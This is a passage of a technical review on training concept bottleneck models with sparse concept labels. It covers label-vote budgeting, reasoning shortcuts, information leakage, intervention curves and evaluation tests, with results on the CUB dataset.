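One vote per cell is better for training, according to the formula for information. Three single votes on different cells provide 3 × 0.28 = 0.83 bits, while a majority of three on one cell provides 0.52. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises this to 0.59, since a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time. Spreading the votes still provides about 40% more information than that, because the second and third votes on a cell partly repeat the first.

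This calculation assumes that unlabelled images are available, every vote takes the same amount of time and the model can average out random errors. None of the studies above tests the choice directly. Park and colleagues found sharp losses when 10% and 20% of labels were flipped, which suggests that an ordinary CBM averages out errors poorly and would favour cleaner labels. But if opening an image takes most of the annotator's time, having a second person open it again adds a lot of work.

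If a team does want a majority of three, it should start with two votes per cell and ask a third person only when the first two disagree. They disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, so each cell needs 2.32 votes on average. The majority label is the same, but the same number of votes covers 43% of the cells instead of 33%.

Repeated votes help less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone mislabels the same 10% of cells, for example by calling rufous bellies red, and makes independent errors on about 11% of the rest. Each person's overall error rate is still 20%, but a majority of three is wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more voters can't bring that rate below 10%. A clearer definition of "red" would help more than another vote because it could prevent the shared mistakes.

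Even a team that spreads its votes should double-label a small random sample. If two annotators disagree on a share d of the cells, and their errors are independent and equally frequent, each has an error rate of

γ = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Disagreement on 32% of the cells gives the familiar 20%. Shared mistakes don't appear in this figure, so it is a lower limit.

Test labels have a stronger claim to repeated votes, since errors there distort the measurement itself. If a model has a true concept accuracy of 95% and the test labels contain 20% independent errors, its measured accuracy is

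0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%

With three votes per test label, the same model would score 86%.

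## Do the concepts still mean what their names say?

A concept score gets its meaning from the examples that people labelled for that concept. When most of those labels are missing, much of the training signal comes from the task labels, and many different sets of concepts can explain the same task labels. The number of concept labels needed to rule out the wrong sets depends on the task, the model's design and what it can learn from the unlabelled images.

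### Two switches and one lamp

Suppose a model has to predict whether a lamp is on from a photograph of the two switches that control it. The lamp is on if exactly one switch is up (exclusive-or). The concepts are "left switch up" and "right switch up". The label predictor is the exclusive-or rule, and the concept predictor learns only from the task labels.

| True state (left, right) | Lamp | Concept predictions that give the right answer |
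|---|---|---|
| down, down | off | down, down or up, up |
| up, up | off | down, down or up, up |
| up, down | on | up, down or down, up |
| down, up | on | up, down or down, up |

Every row allows two predictions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to relabel the four states without task errors, and only one of them is correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the general formula. If a task label can result from M concept states, the model can map each state to any of the M, so the label contributes a factor of M^M. With three switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number are up, four states produce each answer, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 relabellings.

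Four of the 16 relabellings keep the four states distinct. One is correct, and the other three exchange the two switches, reverse up and down on both switches, or make both changes. The other twelve merge states, for instance by predicting "both down" whenever the lamp is off.

Two fully labelled photographs can identify the correct one-to-one relabelling. A photograph with both switches down rules out two of the four candidates, and one with only the left switch up leaves only one. Two photographs with the lamp off would not be enough, because the model could still confuse "only left up" with "only right up". If the model can also merge states, each label fixes how the model must read only the state it shows. It then takes four labelled photographs, one per state, to reduce the candidates from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

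Training a second network to reconstruct the input from the concepts can discourage merging. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) tried this on three bits, where it cuts the number of concept mappings that fit the labels from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576, but the trained model still learned wrong concepts.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives bounds on the number of labels needed in the one-to-one case. If k wrong relabellings fit the task and each question has r possible answers, finding the correct relabelling takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and at most as many as there are states on which the relabellings disagree. For the switches, the bounds are 1 and 4, and the true number is 2. In the paper's own example, a model has to identify four digits from two sums. Eight one-to-one relabellings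 fit, and two well-chosen labels are enough to rule out the wrong ones.

A model's design can reduce the number of concept labels it needs. If the same detector examines each switch separately, it can only be right or reversed, so one label is enough. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) trained a model on the exclusive-or of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. All 20 runs solved the task, but 11 read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. With three switches and a shared detector, reversing them all would change the answer, so the task labels alone rule out the reversal. With four switches, reversing them all leaves the answer unchanged, so the task labels can't rule it out. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), every model tested on the exclusive-or of four bits had a concept accuracy of 50%.

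These counts assume that a model treats all photographs of the same state alike, so one label covers them all. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) relies on a similar assumption for handwritten digits. If a model is given only the sum of two digits, it can read every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. One labelled image of each digit resolves this ambiguity, provided that other images of the digit resemble it. A white belly in deep shade may not resemble the labelled example, so the counts are best read as minimums.

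### Learning the rule as well

A CBM usually has to learn its label predictor too, which leaves room for more errors. Suppose the lamp rule can be any table that assigns "on" or "off" to the four predicted states. If a table assigns "off" to n states, each of the two true lamp-off states can map to any of those n, and each of the two true lamp-on states to any of the other 4 − n. That gives n² × (4 − n)² relabellings per table. There are 4 tables with n = 1, 6 with n = 2 and 4 with n = 3, so 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168 combinations of table and relabelling predict the lamp perfectly.

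Only 8 of these have each score follow one switch, possibly in reverse, with a table that corrects for the reversal. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) say in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that such a model has the "intended semantics", because a person could recover the true concepts by renaming the scores. They call the others joint reasoning shortcuts. In a task about whether the sum of two small digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model has to learn it.

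Their main theorem says when task labels are enough. If no joint shortcut exists that gives one definite answer for every state, then any model that fits the task labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The proof needs three assumptions, and bird photographs violate at least the first two:

- The image always reveals the true concepts, which is false if a branch hides the belly.
- The concepts fully determine the task label, which is false if the concept list is too short.
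- The label predictor is never more confident about a mixture of two concept states with different answers than about the more clear-cut of the two.

Species labels alone can't determine which concept lists are true, because any 200 distinct lists would identify 200 species equally well.

In the experiments, how well a CBM learned the intended concepts without any concept labels depended heavily on the task. Its concept F1 was 0.99 when the task was to add two digits, which allows no shortcuts. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, its concept F1 was 0.09, although its task F1 was 0.90.

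Bortolotti and colleagues then excluded from the training data all pairs of an even digit followed by an odd digit, and used those pairs as a separate test. Some models received concept labels for all training images. In some, the label predictor also trained directly on the true concepts.

| Concept labels | Label predictor trained on true concepts | Task F1, familiar pairs | Task F1, new pairs |
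|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even complete concept labels did not produce a reliable label predictor by themselves. In independent training, Koh and colleagues train the label predictor on the true concepts, which requires no extra labeling once the concept labels exist.

Bortolotti and colleagues also varied the share of concept labels. More labels improved every measure. Three popular ways of learning from unlabelled data did not improve concept F1, even together: reconstructing the input, spreading predictions evenly over the concepts, and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists finding effective remedies without much labelling as an open problem.

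### When labels only have to match names to variables

A model can need fewer concept labels if it has already separated the concepts using unlabelled data. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) assumes that an encoder outputs variables that each correspond to exactly one concept. Labels are then needed only to learn which variable belongs to which concept and how to convert its values. The method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant variables to zero, and picks the variable with the largest remaining weights.

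To estimate the weights with an error of at most E, this number of labelled examples is sufficient:

n ≥ 64 c² σ² (p + √(8p · ln(d/δ)) + 8 · ln(d/δ)) / E²

Here σ is the noise in the labels, p is the number of features computed from each variable, δ is the accepted risk of failure, and c grows with the correlation between variables. The match is correct if E is at most half the size of the true weights. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm, so a longer list of concepts requires few additional examples. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 112 raises n by only 41%.

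However, the formula greatly overestimates how many labelled examples are needed. If σ equals E and correlations stay below 0.036, it gives about 63,000 for 10 concepts and 89,000 for 112. The theorem also requires all correlations to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, but the correlation between "black back" and "black wings" would be higher.

In practice, far fewer labels were often enough. The table shows the percentage of variables that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong concept. The first two rows give results for the same simulated time series with ten variables, and the third for computer-drawn scenes of 3D objects.

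| Encoder | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, time series | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| iVAE, time series | 56 | 41 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| CITRIS-VAE, 3D scenes | 49 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder mattered more than the number of labels, because more labels can't make up for information that the encoder has mixed up or lost. With 10,000 labelled examples, every iVAE variable had the right name, but these variables explained only 28% of the variation in the concepts on average. DMS-VAE's variables explained 72% with 20 labelled examples.

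The methods that learn such encoders rely on extra structure in the data, such as sequences over time. Nothing guarantees that each number in a CLIP or DINO embedding stands for one concept, so the theorem doesn't apply to the pretrained models that CBMs usually build on. Still, the result explains why a few hundred labels help a lot in only some cases.

### What fills an unlabelled score

In joint training, a photograph without concept labels contributes only the task loss, L_task(f(g(x)), y). The magpie in deep shade illustrates the effect. The toy model gives "magpie" a probability of 0.40, and the magpie's lead over the crow is −2 × black back + 4 × white belly + 2 × long tail. The slope of the task loss with respect to each concept prediction is therefore −0.60 times its weight:

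- black back: +1.2
- white belly: −2.4
- long tail: −1.2

To reduce the loss, training raises the scores for "white belly" and "long tail". It also lowers "black back", although the bird's back is plainly black, because a black back counts in favour of crows. A concept label would nearly cancel that last change, since the concept loss would add a slope of −1/0.9 = −1.1 for "black back". The slopes would be the same even if a branch hid the belly and the tail. Over many such photographs, the three scores increasingly indicate a species rather than describe the bird.

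A larger weight λ on the concept loss doesn't prevent this drift on unlabelled photographs, since they have no concept loss. Training the concept predictor first, on concept labels alone, and then freezing it prevents the drift but usually lowers task accuracy, especially when the concept list is short.

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be a true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the task label. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning the score gives more information about the task label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score gives more information about another concept than C does.

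A single concept score can leak a lot of information about the label without any loss of concept accuracy. A yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit of information, while telling 200 equally common species apart takes 7.6 bits. But a model could encode the species in the decimals of its "white belly" score, using 0.501 for the first species, 0.502 for the second, and so on up to 0.700. All 200 values count as "present". If x is the "white belly" score and xₖ is the code for species k, even a linear label predictor could decode the species by giving each one the score 2xₖ · x − xₖ², which is highest for the species whose code is closest to x.

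### Is leakage always harmful?

Because of leakage, the model's explanation in this example is "it has a white belly", but its prediction depends on the third decimal of the belly score. If a user confirms the white belly by setting the score to 1, this erases the species code, and a correct prediction may become wrong. The leaked information may also come from the background, in which case the prediction can fail when the birds appear somewhere else.

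*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* responds that a model with a short concept list must either be inaccurate or use information from outside the list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation must contain the task information that the named concepts lack, and it must keep each concept's own information in a separate part, so that an intervention can change that part without destroying the rest. Putting unnamed scores next to the named ones meets the second condition by design, but encoding the species in the decimals of the "white belly" score does not.

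The main evidence comes from the hybrid model described earlier, with 22 named and 500 unnamed scores. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five scores with the largest weights for each species in its label predictor with those in an independently trained CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two CBMs trained with different random seeds (4.5). Without the additional intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. The hybrid model therefore gives the named concepts about the same importance relative to one another as the CBM does. But the comparison ignores all smaller weights, and 500 of them can together outweigh the five largest. The unnamed scores must matter, since they account for the model's 26-point lead in species accuracy.

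The paper argues that the safety concerns about leakage, such as reliance on misleading correlations, apply to neural networks in general, and it doesn't try to refute them.

The defence is convincing when the concept list is short, but it gives little support when many images lack concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga's models had few concepts, and every training image had labels for all of them. The intervention loss needs these labels because it sets each named concept to its true value. If only a tenth of the images have concept labels, the loss can be computed in full only for that tenth. On the remaining images, the task loss can still change the named scores themselves, which is the kind of leakage the paper does not call benign.

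### A tenth of the labels on CUB

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, looked for signs of such problems inside the network. They worked with filters, the units of an image network that each respond to one pattern, and sorted them into 16 groups that tend to respond to the same images. They then computed three scores:

- **Group coherence** is high if the filters in a group all correlate most strongly with the same concept. A filter with a correlation of 0.5 with its group's concept and 0.6 with another one contributes 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.
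- **Concept coverage** is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to its main group. If "white belly" has ten relevant filters and four are in that group, its coverage is 0.4.
- **Concept integrity** is the square root of coherence times coverage.

Their model, LDCBM, is an ordinary CBM with an added loss that makes each filter respond more like the others in its group and less like those outside it. The table shows concept accuracy, then task accuracy, in per cent, on CUB with all, a fifth and a tenth of the concept labels. Retention is the share of task accuracy that remains with a tenth of the labels. The last three columns describe the models trained on all the labels.

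| Model | All labels | 20% | 10% | Retention at 10% | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 90.8 / 65.3 | 89.6 / 24.1 | 85.5 / 10.4 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| CEM | 91.5 / 68.8 | 90.1 / 60.7 | 90.1 / 59.4 | 86% | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| LDCBM | 90.6 / 68.7 | 88.5 / 63.7 | 88.3 / 63.5 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

(The abstract gives LDCBM's retention at 10% as approximately 93%, which is the table's figure for 20%.)

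Huang and colleagues point out that retention rises with coherence. It does not rise with coverage or integrity, since the CEM has the lowest values of both but keeps 86% of its task accuracy. With only three models, each measure has a one-in-six chance of matching the retention ranking by luck, and there were three measures to choose from. Each result also comes from a single training run, as the paper acknowledges.

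Retention is also a poor guide to whether the concepts have kept their meaning. With 20% of the labels, the ordinary CBM predicted the concepts slightly more accurately than LDCBM (89.6% compared with 88.5%), yet it identified only 24.1% of the birds, while LDCBM identified 63.7%. Concept accuracy can't explain that gap. The exact values of LDCBM's concept scores may contain extra information about the species, or the CBM's label predictor may have trained badly. Huang and colleagues take high retention as a sign that the link between concepts and task has survived, but leakage would also produce high retention.

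The models rank differently on concept accuracy. If they used the usual 112 concepts, predicting that every concept is absent would be about 80% accurate. On that assumption, the CEM kept 88% of its lead over this baseline when trained with a tenth of the labels, LDCBM kept 78% and the CBM kept 51%.

The integrity scores only measure correlation with the labels, so a filter that recognises a species by its head can count as a good "white belly" filter. The scores also depend on the number of groups; LDCBM's is 0.69 with 8 groups and 0.38 with 64. Huang and colleagues warn that, with few concept labels, a high score may reflect shortcuts or concepts that occur together.

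### What a rising intervention curve shows

Papers on semi-supervised CBMs often use interventions as evidence that their concepts are meaningful. Researchers correct more and more concepts at test time and plot the task accuracy. Hu and colleagues did this on CUB and AwA2 for SSCBM trained with a tenth of the concept labels. On CUB, they corrected related concepts, such as all breast colours, together. SSCBM's accuracy rose steadily and ended at about the level of a CBM and a CEM trained on all the labels. In one example, changing the wing colour to brown changed the prediction from "Swainson warbler" to the correct "great crested flycatcher".

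*Concept-Consistent Semi-Supervised Learning for Concept Bottleneck Models via Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Propagation* reports similar curves for FixCBM. FixCBM was more accurate than SSCBM and the CEM trained on neighbours' pseudo-labels, especially after only a few corrections. With all concepts corrected, every model reached a similarly high accuracy. According to the paper, this means that the remaining errors came mostly from wrong concept predictions, and a steep curve is a sign of good concepts.

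The end of such a curve doesn't measure how good the concept predictor is, because in a CBM with one score per concept, correcting every concept replaces all of the predictor's output. Replacing the predictor with random guesses would leave the end point unchanged and make the curve steeper, because it would start lower. On CUB, taking corrections from the species list inflates the gains further.

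The middle of the curve is more informative. If a model has reversed both switches, it predicts "down, up" for a photograph with only the left switch up, and its answer for the lamp is still correct, "on". If a user corrects only the left switch, the prediction becomes "up, up" and the answer changes to "off". Correcting the right switch too changes it back to "on". The same happens for every other state, so task accuracy goes from 100% to 0% and back to 100%. A curve that rises from the first correction therefore rules out this kind of reversal, but not leakage or the lookup shortcut.

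A network can learn to use concept corrections well without being equally good at predicting the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on CUB with no concept loss, chose 22 of its units, and set them to the true concept values for the intervention loss. Correcting these units at test time improved the species predictions, much as in a CBM. But without corrections, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the hybrid model.

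### Tests for a model trained on few labels

Four tests together would catch most of the failures described here, though no single result can show that a score measures the concept it is named after. All four need some images with trustworthy labels that were not used in training.

Each concept needs its own AUC or F1, reported next to the score from always predicting the more common answer. These scores are less precise when there are few positive examples. If a concept occurs in 15 of 300 test images and the measured AUC is 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14. A stricter test computes the AUC separately within each class and averages the results. A model that only recognizes the species and outputs its typical concepts would give magpies similar white-belly scores whether or not the belly is visible, so its AUC within that class would be close to 0.5. This test needs per-image labels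 that vary within classes.

Intervention tests should replace predicted concept values with both correct and deliberately wrong ones. The person making the corrections should look at the photograph without knowing the class, and should correct one concept at a time in random order. Correct values should improve the task predictions on average from the first correction. If wrong values don't make the predictions worse, the label predictor is ignoring the concepts. Repeating the test with shuffled concept predictions shows how much of the improvement comes from the corrections alone.

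**Occlusion of the relevant part.** Covering the belly should reduce the model's confidence about the belly's colour, while covering an equally large area elsewhere should have little effect. In the CUB audit, models trained on class-level labels often failed this test. In one example from Huang and colleagues, covering the relevant parts of a hummingbird raised several of the affected concept scores, and the CBM still named the species correctly. They also covered the background of the CUB photographs, which should hardly matter. Concept accuracy fell by about 6% of its original value, but species accuracy fell by 41% to 49%, even though all three models had trained on the full set of labels. The test is worth repeating with blurring or another fill colour, because a covered image looks unnatural and a grey patch can resemble a grey belly.

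One way to test for leakage is to take the test images in which a concept is truly present and train a small classifier on some of them to predict the task label from that concept's score alone. The classifier is tested on the rest, and the process is repeated for images in which the concept is absent. The true concept is constant within each group, so doing better than always guessing the group's most common class means the score contains additional information. A small advantage can be harmless, because white bellies, for example, are easier to see on some species than on others. A quicker check, which needs no concept labels, is to round all scores to 0 or 1, retrain the label predictor on them and compare its task accuracy with the original. Some loss is normal, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. A collapse in accuracy means the model relied heavily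 on the decimals, but a small loss doesn't rule out leakage, since the lookup shortcut works just as well with zeros and ones.
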